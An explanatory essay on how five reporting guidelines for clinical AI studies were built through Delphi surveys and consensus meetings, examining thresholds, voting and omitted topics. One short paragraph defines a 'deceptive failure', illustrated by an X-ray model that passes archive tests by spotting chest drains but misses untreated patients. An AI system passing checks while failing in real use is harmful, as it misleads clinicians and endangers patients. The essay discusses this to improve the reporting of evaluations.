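# Reporting guidelines for clinical AI: how expert consensus made them and what they leave out

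## What a reporting guideline is and how a Delphi survey produces one

A reporting guideline is a checklist of the minimum information that a published study of a given type should contain. Medical researchers work through the checklist while writing up a study, and several journals require them to submit the completed list with each manuscript. Since 2020, researchers have published five such guidelines for studies of clinical AI, which is software, usually built with machine learning, that detects disease, predicts what will happen to a patient or recommends treatment. The developers of all five chose the contents by surveying invited experts and having them vote, a procedure they took from older guidelines for general medical research.

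### Why medicine has checklists for papers

A doctor can act on a trial only if the paper describes what the researchers did, and often it does not. Moher, Schulz and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines*, cite a check of 80 trials and systematic reviews (papers that pool earlier studies of the same question) that the journal *Evidence-Based Medicine* had summarised for physicians. It found that 41 of them described the treatment inadequately. Those treatments may well have worked, but a physician could hardly have given them to a patient based on the paper's description.

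Missing details can also hide bias. In a randomised trial, chance should decide who gets the new treatment, but assignment is no longer random if the doctor enrolling patients can see which treatment comes next and steers sicker patients away from it. Trialists prevent this by concealing the allocation, for example in sequentially numbered containers. When a paper omits that detail, readers cannot judge whether assignment stayed random. Moher and colleagues also point to evidence that authors frequently omit analyses of outcomes they had named in the protocol, the plan they wrote before the trial. The late statistician Douglas Altman wrote, "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done", a line quoted in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* (Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2020).

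An item is one numbered request in the checklist. Item 4a of TRIPOD, a guideline for studies of prediction models, begins "Describe the study design or source of data", and authors must do this separately for the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. A longer companion paper, the "explanation and elaboration", usually justifies the items one by one. Moher and colleagues wrote that CONSORT's gave, for each item, an example of good reporting from a real paper, the reason for wanting the information, evidence that neglecting the matter biases results, and evidence of how often papers omit it. They gave the length of the checklist article as about 2,000 words and that of the explanation as 10,000 to 20,000. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* still pairs a rationale with published examples.

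Ideally, a guideline includes an item because research shows that studies go wrong where authors neglect it. Moher and colleagues concede that few items have such support. More often, developers include an item because they agree that the information matters, so the way they collect and count opinions largely decides what goes on the list.

A reporting guideline sets the minimum content of a paper but does not prescribe how to run the study. CONSORT's item on blinding (keeping patients, staff or assessors unaware of who got which treatment) has long opened with the words "If done", so a trial without blinding could satisfy it. Likewise, an item in an AI guideline can only require authors to state whether they looked for a system's errors.

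A guideline also does not grade the quality of a study. Logullo and colleagues object to turning checklists into scores, because teams may choose different cutoffs for a well-reported paper, such as 70% or 80% of the items, when the items are a minimum that should be met in full. Auditors of published papers still measure adherence, the share of a guideline's items that a study reports. TRIPOD's developers made this less arbitrary by writing a separate scoring form that splits each item into yes-or-no questions.

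### CONSORT, its relatives and the EQUATOR Network

CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, covers randomised trials and dates from 1996. Its developers revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025, and the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) has 30 items and a diagram for tracking participants through the trial. SPIRIT covers trial protocols. STARD covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a test's results with the best available way of establishing who has the disease. TRIPOD covers prediction models, which estimate the chance that a person has a condition or will develop it. Developers can also write an extension, a set of items added to an existing guideline for a particular type of study. The CONSORT extension for treatments other than drugs, such as surgery, elaborated 11 of the 22 items that CONSORT then had.

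The EQUATOR Network, launched in 2008, brings together researchers, journal editors, funders and guideline developers. According to its *What we do and how we are organised*, it runs a free online library of reporting guidelines and helps people develop new ones. It also keeps a public register of reporting guidelines in preparation, which its toolkit page *Getting ready to develop your guideline* invites developers to join. It does not register clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on how to treat patients. Its chair, the statistician Gary Collins, led the development of TRIPOD and TRIPOD+AI and worked on CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI, so the network's leadership overlaps with the makers of the AI guidelines.

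The network's method, which Moher and colleagues published in 2010, has 18 steps. A steering group (they call it the executive group) checks that a need exists, searches the literature for evidence of poor reporting, raises money and picks participants. It then runs a Delphi survey, holds a meeting of at most about 30 people over one to three days, and writes the checklist. Moher and colleagues put the cost of the meeting at roughly 75,000 Canadian dollars. They mark seven entries in their list as core, including preparing for the meeting and discussing each item. They recommend the literature review and the Delphi survey but don't mark them as core. The network's later toolkit, in *Developing your reporting guideline*, keeps the same sequence and suggests that subject experts make up at least a quarter of the group.

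### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer began developing Delphi in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Nobody could look up the answer, and in an ordinary meeting the most senior or most talkative person might have decided it. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, gives three features meant to prevent that: anonymous answers, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, and a statistical summary that serves as the group's answer.

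In a typical Delphi survey for a reporting guideline, the steering group first draws up candidate items from the literature. Invited experts then rate the importance of each item in an online questionnaire, for example on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing how any individual colleague voted. They can also comment or propose further items. The organisers send everyone a summary of the ratings, often with the comments, and the experts rate again. There are normally two or three rounds. An item qualifies if the share of experts who rate it highly reaches the inclusion threshold, which the organisers should have set in advance. Items in doubt go to a consensus meeting, where a smaller group discusses them and votes if necessary.

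In 1968 Dalkey tested the accuracy of group judgements in ten experiments with students from the University of California, Los Angeles, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions of the kind an almanac can settle. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimates more accurate and face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. The result transfers poorly to checklists, because whether an item is essential cannot be looked up, and Dalkey confined the findings to factual questions. The guideline process also ends with a face-to-face meeting, the format that did worse in the experiments, but Moher and colleagues have a reasonable case for it, since participants can hear and question the evidence for each item.

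RAND later published a much harsher verdict in *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which concluded that the conventional method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and should be replaced by rigorous questionnaire research. MacFarlane and Zierhut (2025), in *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, still find little rigorous testing of whether Delphi results are valid. This is partly because people use the method when they lack data to check the results against.

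### Where the method is weak

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as consensus in a Delphi survey. MacFarlane and Zierhut cite a review of 126 Delphi studies that defined it in 33 different ways. They also describe a reanalysis in which Grant and colleagues applied 25 published definitions to the same sets of votes, and between 0% and 84% of the items reached consensus depending on the definition. In one review covered by *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, the cut-off for agreement ranged from 20% to 100%. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* reports that about 26% of studies never define consensus. Organisers who set the threshold after seeing the votes could in effect choose the checklist. The rating scale also affects the result. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reports a comparison of scales with three, five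 and nine points, all with a 75% cut-off, in which the nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least.

There is also no standard definition of an expert. Organisers tend to choose people by reputation, affiliation and recommendation, which MacFarlane and Zierhut warn can reproduce existing hierarchies. If one profession outnumbers the others, the result can favour that profession's views. Similar people also agree more easily. As an extreme example, Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, put 180 questions about the future of pathology to three language models, five times each. Every model reached consensus on more questions than the 24 human experts in an earlier survey, who reached it on 141. Five answers from one model share a single source, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.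 Dropout can also inflate agreement, because when dissenters leave between rounds, the remaining votes look more united even though nobody has changed their mind.

Anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by whatever one sees first, begins with the starting list. In one review that MacFarlane and Zierhut cite, 48% of Delphi studies skipped the opening round in which experts propose their own ideas, so the panel reacted to a list somebody else had drafted. In later rounds, the group's own ratings also influence panellists. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's view if they learned that agreement was above 75%. Majorities sway minorities even when the majority is wrong, and by the last rounds some panellists go along simply to finish. Giving written reasons alongside the percentages may help, though researchers dispute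 how much. For a new technology, the starting list is probably the greater worry, because a hazard that the early literature hardly discussed may never be put to the panel.

Papers on consensus exercises often leave out details that readers need to judge the exercise, and two groups have responded with reporting guidelines for such papers. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) presents a 35-item guideline that covers every kind of consensus method in biomedicine. Papers that follow it must state and justify their definition of consensus, explain how the panel was chosen, and disclose whether the steering group took part in the panel's decisions. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) presents DELPHISTAR, which has 38 items and covers only Delphi surveys. Both guidelines appeared too late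 for the developers of CONSORT-AI, SPIRIT-AI and DECIDE-AI to use.

Each group ran a Delphi survey to write its list, and ACCORD's shows how much power can stay with the organisers. An item qualified if at least 80% of the panel agreed with it over two rounds. The item on describing the role of patients and the public got 87.5% agreement, then 73.1%, then 76.0%, so it failed. The steering group reinstated it by eleven votes to none because it considered patients essential to many consensus exercises. Gattrell and colleagues report all of this openly and defend it, and the item is sensible. The final 76.0% would have passed the 75% threshold that Niederberger and colleagues used for DELPHISTAR.

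### Five guidelines for AI, and four safety matters

Four of the five AI guidelines each build on an older checklist. The exception is DECIDE-AI, which covers the stage between laboratory testing and a full trial, when a small number of clinicians first use a system on real patients. TRIPOD+AI's developers first announced it as TRIPOD-ML, for machine learning, and then called it TRIPOD-AI, so both names appear in older papers about the project. The latest of the five is STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

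| Guideline | Type of study | Year | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | Protocols of randomised trials of AI interventions | 2020 | SPIRIT |
| CONSORT-AI | Reports of randomised trials of AI interventions | 2020 | CONSORT |
| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale evaluation of AI decision support in live clinical use | 2022 | None |
| TRIPOD+AI | Development and testing of prediction models, with or without machine learning | 2024 | TRIPOD |
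| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy of AI systems | 2025 | STARD |

The older checklists were developed largely for drugs and conventional tests. A tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, but an AI system's output depends on the data it receives, and the manufacturer can change the system overnight. These differences raise four safety issues.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data the model receives in use. For example, a hospital might buy software trained on images from one make of X-ray machine and run it on images from another. The error rate may rise even though the software has not changed.

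Model updating is any change to a model after its developers first built it. It includes retraining, replacement with a new version, and recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to match the rates doctors observe. If a manufacturer swaps its stroke-detection software for a new release halfway through a trial, the result reflects a mixture of two products. The problem is permanent for a continuously learning system, which keeps training on new data while in use.

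A deceptive failure looks like success to the people checking the system or in its tests, whether or not the system has anything like an aim to mislead. For example, a model might find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays by recognising the drain that doctors insert to treat them. It scores well on a hospital's archive because many of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain. In the emergency department, it misses the untreated patients it was bought to find.

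Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to measure a system's performance and harms once it is in routine use. For example, a hospital with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might compare each month's alerts with the patients who developed sepsis and count the cases the alarm missed.

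## How CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI were made

One team made both CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, starting in May 2019 and publishing them on 9 September 2020. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) describes the work on CONSORT-AI, and *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the work on SPIRIT-AI. The project followed the EQUATOR method of 2010. A steering group of 15 oversaw it, and four of its members, the "Operations Team", drafted the items and later edited them.

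The team had reason to expect poor reporting. According to the University of Birmingham's *Ensuring quality and safety in artificial intelligence (AI) for healthcare*, fewer than 1% of the studies in the team's earlier work had a design or reporting good enough to inspire confidence in the results. At that time, most published evidence on medical AI came from running software on stored data. Randomised trials were only beginning to appear, and the team wanted a standard in place before there were many.

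### Seven trials and 29 candidate items

On 13 May 2019 the team searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials, for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning". It found 316 trials, of which 62 were complete and seven had published results.

The seven studies tested a system for diagnosing and managing childhood cataracts, automatic diet prescriptions for diabetes in pregnancy, internet-based exercise for knee pain, software to help patients keep taking blood thinners, a planner for internal radiotherapy of the prostate, a wearable device for children with autism, and a method of predicting how food affects blood sugar. Two of the papers referred to CONSORT, and one came with an unpublished protocol.

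The Operations Team searched these studies for anything specific to AI and rewrote what it found as candidate items. It also drew on its members' earlier review of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) for detecting disease in medical images. After consulting the steering group and 19 other experts, it had 29 candidates, all relevant to trial reports and 26 also relevant to protocols.

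The imaging review probably shaped the list a good deal. Only the cataract trial concerned diagnosis, yet most of the examples in the finished guidelines are diagnostic, such as a mammogram, a CT scan, a tissue slide, a colonoscopy video and a photograph of a skin lesion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the dominance of detection, diagnosis and triage in medical AI probably influenced which items the group favoured. They expect the items will need to be reviewed once more AI systems deliver treatment themselves.

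The search also covered only one registry and left out the terms "clinical decision support systems" and "expert systems", the usual names in the 1990s for software with similar risks. The experts never actively discussed those older systems, so the checklist reflects what hospitals had learned from them only by chance. Seven is a low count even for trials of newer systems. Liu and colleagues cite six further randomised trials in their introduction, all from 2019 or 2020, and five of them concern endoscopy, the examination of the gut with a camera.

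### The survey and the meeting

In September 2019 the team invited 169 experts to the Delphi survey. The steering group suggested names, the people it contacted could suggest others, and some people volunteered after the team announced the project in a journal. The panel included clinicians, statisticians, regulators and patients. Of those invited, 103 (about 61%) answered the first round and 91 answered the second.

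Participants rated each candidate item from 1 to 9, once for protocols and once for reports. Scores of 1 to 3 meant "not important", 4 to 6 "important but not critical", and 7 to 9 "important and critical". They could skip or comment on any item, and at the end they proposed 12 new ones.

It seems that no item was dropped because of its survey score. All 29 original candidates and the 12 new ones went on to the consensus meeting, which makes 41 for CONSORT-AI and 38 for SPIRIT-AI. The survey informed the people at the meeting but did not bind them, so some of the usual worries about Delphi surveys are less pressing here. The choice of a nine-point scale, for example, matters little if no cut-off applies to the ratings. But this also left every decision about content to a group less than a third the size of the survey panel. That group may have been the only people to assess the 12 late proposals,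 since neither paper describes a survey round in which the wider panel rated them.

Thirty-one people chosen from the survey panel met for two days in January 2020 at the University of Birmingham. For each item, they saw the median rating, the spread of ratings and the comments. They discussed whether the item mattered, where it belonged in the parent checklist and how to word it, then voted anonymously by keypad on whether to include it. The steering group had set the threshold for inclusion at 80% beforehand. With all 31 voting, an item needed 25 votes, so seven people could block it.

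Afterwards 34 people tried out a near-final draft. Some had answered the survey without attending the meeting, and others were outsiders who had contacted the team during the survey. The team changed only wording in response. Pilot testers had no way to get an important missing item added, though Liu and colleagues report that nobody suggested a new item at this stage or at the meeting.

### The item that needed two votes

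One item was included even though it did not meet the criteria for inclusion. It requires authors to describe how they assessed and handled input data, the information that the AI system needs to work, when those data were poor or missing. For example, a patient's movements can spoil an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

In the CONSORT-AI vote, 77% were in favour of the item. After what Liu and colleagues call extensive discussion, the group reworded it, agreed unanimously to vote again, and passed it with 97% in favour. If all 31 people voted, the first count was 24 in favour, one short of the 25 required, and the second was 30 to 1.

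Cruz Rivera and colleagues report that the matching SPIRIT-AI item first received 73%, also followed by 97%. No whole number of votes out of 31 comes to 73%, but 22 out of 30 does, so probably someone did not vote. If so, the SPIRIT-AI item was two votes short. The CONSORT-AI figure also fits 23 votes out of 30, with 24 needed, so that item was one vote short whether 30 or 31 people voted.

I don't think the repeat vote manipulated the threshold, because the group voted on a different text and everyone had agreed to vote again. The item is also useful, because bad scans are routine in hospitals and a trial that drops them without saying so will make the software look better than it is. But neither paper prints the wording that failed, so readers cannot judge whether about six people switched because the new text met their objection or because two days of discussion had worn them down. Neither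 paper mentions a second vote on any other item, so any others that narrowly failed were apparently left out.

### The items the group accepted

CONSORT-AI has 14 items, used in addition to the 25 in CONSORT 2010. Eleven are new, and three explain what an existing CONSORT item means for AI. SPIRIT-AI has 15 items, of which 12 are new. The two lists are nearly identical, but SPIRIT-AI also requires protocol authors to describe any earlier evidence for the system, including whether it came from a similar setting and similar patients.

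| Theme | What authors must state | CONSORT-AI | SPIRIT-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | That the intervention uses AI, the type of model, its intended use, its users and its place in patient care | 1a,b (i), 1a,b (ii), 2a (i) | 1 (i), 1 (ii), 6a (i) |
| Earlier evidence | Any existing evidence for the system | None | 6a (ii) |
| Eligibility | Entry criteria for participants and, separately, for input data | 4a (i), 4a (ii) | 10 (i), 10 (ii) |
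| Setting | What each site needs in order to run the system | 4b | 9 |
| Version and input | The version, the source and selection of input data, the handling of poor data, and the part people play in preparing data | 5 (i) to 5 (iv) | 11a (i) to 11a (iv) |
| Output | What the system produces and how it affects care | 5 (v), 5 (vi) | 11a (v), 11a (vi) |
| Errors | Any analysis of performance errors, or why there is none | 19 | 22 |
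| Access | Whether and how others can obtain the system or its code | 25 | 29 |

The intended-use items exist because the same software can do quite different jobs. It might replace a doctor's reading of a scan, add to it, or settle a disagreement between two doctors, and a trial of one use provides little evidence about the others.

The separate entry criteria for data are the least familiar part of the guidelines for anyone used to drug trials. Suppose a patient qualifies for a trial because she can lie flat for a CT scan, but the scan is too blurred for the software. Authors must report this as an exclusion at the level of input data, and say who made the decision, when and how. She never enters the trial if staff reject the scan before randomisation. If they reject it afterwards, she counts as excluded from the analysis, and authors must account for her in the trial's flow diagram.

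Several items concern the people who use the AI system. A pathologist may choose which region of a tissue slide the software examines, and an endoscopist may choose which video clip. If the system then misses a cancer, either the software or that choice could be at fault, so readers need to know what instructions and training the staff had. Authors must also explain how the output was used. For a system that gives a percentage likelihood of skin cancer, they should state the percentage above which doctors removed the lesion and report any cases in which doctors departed from the plan. Where relevant, they must describe the control group's information and decisions in the same way, so that readers can compare the groups.

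The item on access requires authors to state whether and how others can obtain the system or its code, including any restrictions, so a company that shares nothing can satisfy it by saying so.

### The candidates the group rejected

The meeting rejected most of the candidate items it discussed. Liu and colleagues list the rejected candidates, with their survey scores and votes, in a supplementary table, but the article itself gives only enough information to estimate their number. Three of the 14 CONSORT-AI items each combine two candidates, and the two eligibility items come from splitting one. If the other nine each came from a single candidate, the group used 16 of the 41 candidates and rejected 25. By the same reasoning, it rejected 20 or 21 of the 38 SPIRIT-AI candidates, depending on whether the eligibility items there also came from one candidate. The article does not report how many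 of the survey panel's 12 proposals the group accepted.

The group reserved new items for subjects that the parent checklist did not cover adequately, so it could reject a candidate item even if it thought the subject important. For example, it added no items for the discussion section of a trial report because it considered CONSORT's existing items on limitations, generalisability and interpretation good enough for AI.

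Continuously learning systems are the only excluded topic that both papers name. The group judged them too new, with no tangible examples in healthcare. Liu and colleagues also encourage researchers to compare error rates between groups of patients, but only in their closing discussion, and the checklist has no such item. They suggest that some of the rejected candidate items may still be worth reporting, but authors and journal editors who work from the checklist will not see them there.

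### What the items rest on

Both papers acknowledge that completed trials did not always support the group's decisions. SPIRIT-AI, which covers trial protocols, had less evidence behind it than CONSORT-AI, because Cruz Rivera and colleagues knew of no published protocol for an AI trial.

Other evidence partly filled the gap. For several items Liu and colleagues cite studies of how models fail, including work on the resolution of X-ray images and on chest X-ray models applied to data from a new source. These studies make it plausible that readers need to know the source and condition of the input data. They do not show that trials omitting this information reach misleading results, though evidence of that kind exists for older CONSORT items such as concealed allocation. Journal editors also told the group that submitted manuscripts often left out details of the AI system, but the papers give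 no figures.

The rest is expert judgement, and the argument for relying on it is mainly about timing. CONSORT arrived only after decades of randomised trials that nobody could go back and report properly. Liu and colleagues wanted to act as early as possible because of the commercial and scientific pressure to bring AI into clinics. I find this persuasive for basic facts such as the software version, which any reader would want and authors can supply with almost no effort. It is less persuasive as a reason to trust the choice of what to include and what to leave out. Experts can foresee that blurred scans will cause trouble, but with so few trials they had little chance to learn about problems that appear only when hospitals run a trial.

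That excuse is weaker now. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a later review of compliance with CONSORT-AI, covers 65 randomised trials. A group revising the checklist could start from what those trial reports left out.

### New parent checklists in 2025

In January 2020, the same month as the Birmingham meeting, the groups responsible for CONSORT and SPIRIT met in Oxford, merged, and began updating both checklists. The AI team was therefore adding items to checklists that would soon change. The updated versions came out in April 2025.

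According to the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the group updating CONSORT began by reviewing published criticisms of the guideline and building a database of research on bias in trials. It then ran a three-round survey using a five-point scale, which 317 people answered in the first round, 303 in the second and 290 in the third. Thirty experts met online for two days in March 2023. They took anonymous polls where opinions differed, but the polls were advisory and the meeting had no formal threshold. Compared with the AI project, the update had a survey panel three times as large and far more research to draw on, but its decision rule was looser. Under that rule, the item on poor-quality data would not have needed a second vote.

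Seven of the revised CONSORT's 30 items are new. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) presents a 34-item protocol checklist developed through the same survey and meeting. Both checklists drew on three CONSORT extensions, covering harms, outcomes and non-drug treatments, and on TIDieR, a template for describing treatments. The organisers chose extensions whose items apply to all or many trials. CONSORT-AI was not among them, presumably because AI trials were still a small minority.

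The new versions of CONSORT and SPIRIT number their items differently, so the numbers of the AI items no longer match. CONSORT-AI's six items on the AI system carry the number 5, which in CONSORT 2010 was the description of the treatment. In CONSORT 2025, item 5 covers funding and conflicts of interest, and the treatment has moved to item 13. CONSORT-AI item 19, on performance errors, was grouped with harms, but item 19 now covers whether the staff enrolling patients could see the random allocation sequence. SPIRIT-AI's items numbered 11a now correspond to an item on involving patients and the public.

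CONSORT-AI's items would be easy to renumber, but some of their content now overlaps with CONSORT 2025. CONSORT 2025 has an item on sharing data, statistical code and other materials, which is close to CONSORT-AI's item on access. Another new item covers how staff delivered the treatment and whether they followed the plan, which CONSORT-AI already covered for decisions based on the system's output. A revised CONSORT-AI could drop some of its items or merge them into these, leaving room for subjects that the 2020 meeting excluded.

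When the 2025 checklists appeared, the AI extensions were still the 2020 versions. The organisers promised to work with the extensions' leaders to align them with the new checklists, and Chan and colleagues cite SPIRIT-AI as one of the extensions concerned. Until then, the organisers recommended using the existing extensions, but they also told authors to stop using CONSORT 2010 and SPIRIT 2013. On that advice, a team reporting an AI trial has to fill in a 2025 checklist together with an extension written for the version it replaced.

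## How DECIDE-AI, TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI were made

DECIDE-AI, TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI followed the same EQUATOR steps as CONSORT-AI, but they gave their survey panels more power and set different thresholds. DECIDE-AI came out 15 months after its first announcement, while TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI each took about five years, during which language models came into general use.

### DECIDE-AI: open questions before ratings

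In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) compare the small first studies that DECIDE-AI covers to early drug trials, which come before large trials of whether a drug works. They also drew on IDEAL, a framework for evaluating new operations. Surgeons refine a technique while they study it and get better with practice. Similarly, an AI system can be refined during a study, and its users can get better at using it.

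The team had no earlier checklist to extend. It compiled 54 candidate items from a systematic review of AI systems for diagnosis, a search for existing guidance on evaluating clinical AI, and papers that its steering group recommended.

To limit anchoring, the DECIDE-AI team began its first survey round with four open-ended questions about what an early study should report, then asked the experts to rate the 54 items from 1 to 9. The 123 respondents wrote 43,986 words in answer to the open-ended questions. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into 109 themes and used them to find gaps in the list. Panellists also proposed 64 new items.

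As a result, the team reworded or expanded 22 items, reorganised 21 into 13, dropped two, added nine and left nine unchanged, which made 53. A panel of 138 rated the revised list in the second round. The CONSORT-AI panel's 12 proposals seem to have gone to the meeting without any rating by the wider group, so new ideas got a stricter test in DECIDE-AI.

Open questions have limits too. The two researchers had to decide which of the panel's opinions pointed to an omission, though they posted summaries of the feedback on every item in a public repository. Panel members can only raise issues they already think about, and the steering group had recommended 83 of the 123 first-round respondents.

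Sixteen people met online on 14, 15 and 16 June 2021 to discuss every item and vote on it anonymously. To be accepted, an item needed 80% of the votes, not counting blanks and abstentions. The group accepted 17 AI-specific items, divided into 28 parts, and ten generic ones, such as the study's objectives and the authors' conflicts of interest. DECIDE-AI needed its own generic items because, unlike CONSORT-AI, it doesn't extend an existing guideline. Sixteen other experts then commented on whether the AI-specific items were clear and usable, and the team revised the wording.

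### What the DECIDE-AI group left out

The team dropped two items after the first round, both about health economics (what a system costs and whether it is worth the money). They were the only items with a median rating below 7. Both had a median of 6, and the middle half of the ratings ranged from 2 to 9. The panel was sharply split, with at least a quarter rating each item 2 or lower and at least a quarter giving it the top score. Many panellists commented that cost was a separate kind of evaluation. That seems right for a study with a handful of clinicians, and economic evaluations of AI now have their own guideline, CHEERS-AI.

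Interpretability and user trust got further and are harder to dismiss. Interpretability is how well a user can understand why a system gave a particular output. Its supporters said it helps doctors weigh the output against everything else they know about the patient, and that regulators may want it. Other experts replied that an output can be useful even if nobody can explain it. There was also no accepted way to measure interpretability, and the group left it out.

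The group gave the same reason for leaving out trust, even though Vasey and colleagues consider it important. Doctors adjust their trust in a system as they see it succeed and fail, and that affects how often its advice changes a decision. A team planning a large trial needs to know when trust has settled, because a trial that starts too early will measure the doctors' learning along with the system. Vasey and colleagues write that the two omissions show "the tendency of consensus-based guidelines development towards conservatism", since only ideas with wide agreement can reach the threshold.

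The lack of a measure is a weaker reason for leaving out trust than it seems, because a reporting guideline does not require anyone to measure anything. DECIDE-AI has an item on learning curves, which track how users' performance changes with practice, but Vasey and colleagues explain that authors who did not study them can comply by saying so and giving a reason. An item on trust could have worked the same way. DECIDE-AI also has an item on methods for reaching ethical goals such as algorithmic fairness, which has no single agreed measure either. Even though experts were divided over whether developers should modify a system during a study, the group included an item requiring authors to report any modifications.

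However, several experts already thought the list too long for a single paper, and results from a dozen home-made trust questionnaires would be hard to compare. The checklist also covers part of the subject through behaviour, since authors must report how far users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its recommendations, and whether its advice changed their minds. This information shows whether doctors followed the system, but not whether they would have noticed if it had been wrong.

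### How few votes can block an item

An 80% threshold lets a minority block an item. In a group of 16, an item needs 13 votes, so four opponents can block it. At the CONSORT-AI meeting, which had 31 voters, it would have taken seven.

The DECIDE-AI group left out abstentions when calculating the share of votes in favour of an item. Suppose that 12 members favour an item, two oppose it and two abstain. The item has 12 of 14 votes, or 86%, and passes. If abstentions had counted, it would have had 12 of 16, or 75%, and failed. The DECIDE-AI rule is fairer for subjects that some members know little about, because abstaining does not have the same effect as opposing.

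Half of the 16 voters also belonged to the steering group. To pass, an item needed at least five votes from these members and at least five from the other voters.

In a meeting this small, the choice of voters matters a lot. Suppose that three quarters of all suitable experts favour an item, that the organisers pick voters at random and that discussion changes nobody's mind. Under an 80% rule, the item would fail more often than not. It has about a 40% chance of getting the 13 votes it needs from 16 voters, and about a 31% chance of getting the 25 it needs from 31. These figures are only rough guides, because real organisers do not pick voters at random and discussion does change minds.

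### TRIPOD+AI: a long survey and a short agenda

TRIPOD+AI replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team drew up 65 candidate items, starting from the 2015 list and adding material from CONSORT-AI, SPIRIT-AI and several other checklists for machine learning in medicine. The team also used systematic reviews of how researchers had reported and overinterpreted machine-learning models. They therefore knew far more about what authors leave out than the developers of CONSORT-AI, who had only seven published trials to search.

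The survey panel rated each item on a four-step scale from "can be omitted" to "essential for inclusion". The team carried an item forward if at least 70% of its ratings were in the top two steps, desirable and essential, and dropped, merged or reworded the rest. This is a lenient test for a list of minimum requirements, because an item could score 100% without any panellist rating it essential.

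The first round ran in April and May 2021, and 170 of the 292 people invited responded. The second ran from December 2021 to January 2022, and 200 of 395 people responded, rating 59 items.

For TRIPOD+AI, an item on describing how patients and the public had taken part in the research got 69%, about two people short of the threshold. The steering group still put it to the consensus meeting, which voted on it, and it is item 19 of the final checklist. ACCORD's steering group, by contrast, reinstated a similar item itself. The TRIPOD+AI organisers had also met nine members of a patient and public involvement group in April 2022, and two of the group later attended the consensus meeting.

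The TRIPOD+AI meeting took place online on 5 July 2022, with at most 27 people voting. The organisers brought only 17 of the 59 items to it. One was the item on patient involvement, and the other 16 were items that the team had reworded after the second survey round or that had no counterpart in the 2015 checklist. Participants discussed each item and then had one minute to vote. The survey had in effect settled the other 42. At the CONSORT-AI meeting, the group had voted on every candidate item, whatever its survey score. The finished TRIPOD+AI checklist has 27 items, divided into 52 parts.

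The team had announced a slightly different process. In *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI) and risk of bias*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) planned a two-day meeting to discuss and vote on each item, with 70% support needed to keep it. They also planned a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "I don't know" in the middle. The 2024 paper lists the extra session with patients as the only departure from the protocol, but the shorter agenda and the new scale were departures too. Spending the meeting on the doubtful items was a sensible use of 27 people's time. The change of scale matters more, because the scale can affect how much agreement a survey finds, and nobody can know how the item on patient involvement would have fared on the original scale.

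If the meeting kept the planned 70% threshold, an item needed 19 of 27 votes, so nine opponents could block it. An item with three-to-one support in the field would have had about a 79% chance of passing, roughly twice its chance in the DECIDE-AI meeting. At that threshold, CONSORT-AI's item on poor-quality data, which received 77% in its first vote, would have passed without a second.

### STARD-AI: a survey before the list

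STARD-AI's developers consulted experts at an even earlier stage than the DECIDE-AI team did. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2021) set out the plan while the Delphi survey was under way. The team had reviewed the literature in January 2020, surveyed 80 experts in February, collecting more than 2,500 responses, and then held an online focus group with patients and members of the public. They sorted the findings by whether they suggested adding, changing or removing items in the 2015 STARD checklist, and then chose the items for the Delphi survey.

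Under the plan, an item went to the final meeting for discussion if at least 75% of the panel rated it "important" or "very important", and was dropped if at least 75% chose the two lowest ratings. The remaining items went into a second round with the panel's new suggestions, and any still undecided after that also went to the meeting. The team had reason to expect that some would be. *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy*, which describes how STARD 2015 was made, reports that only two of eight unresolved questions reached the same 75% threshold in a second survey of 79 project members.

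Before rating an item again, panellists were to see their own earlier rating and the group's mean. The mean alone would have hidden how divided the panel was on DECIDE-AI's health economics items, because their many very low and many very high ratings would have averaged out to a middling score.

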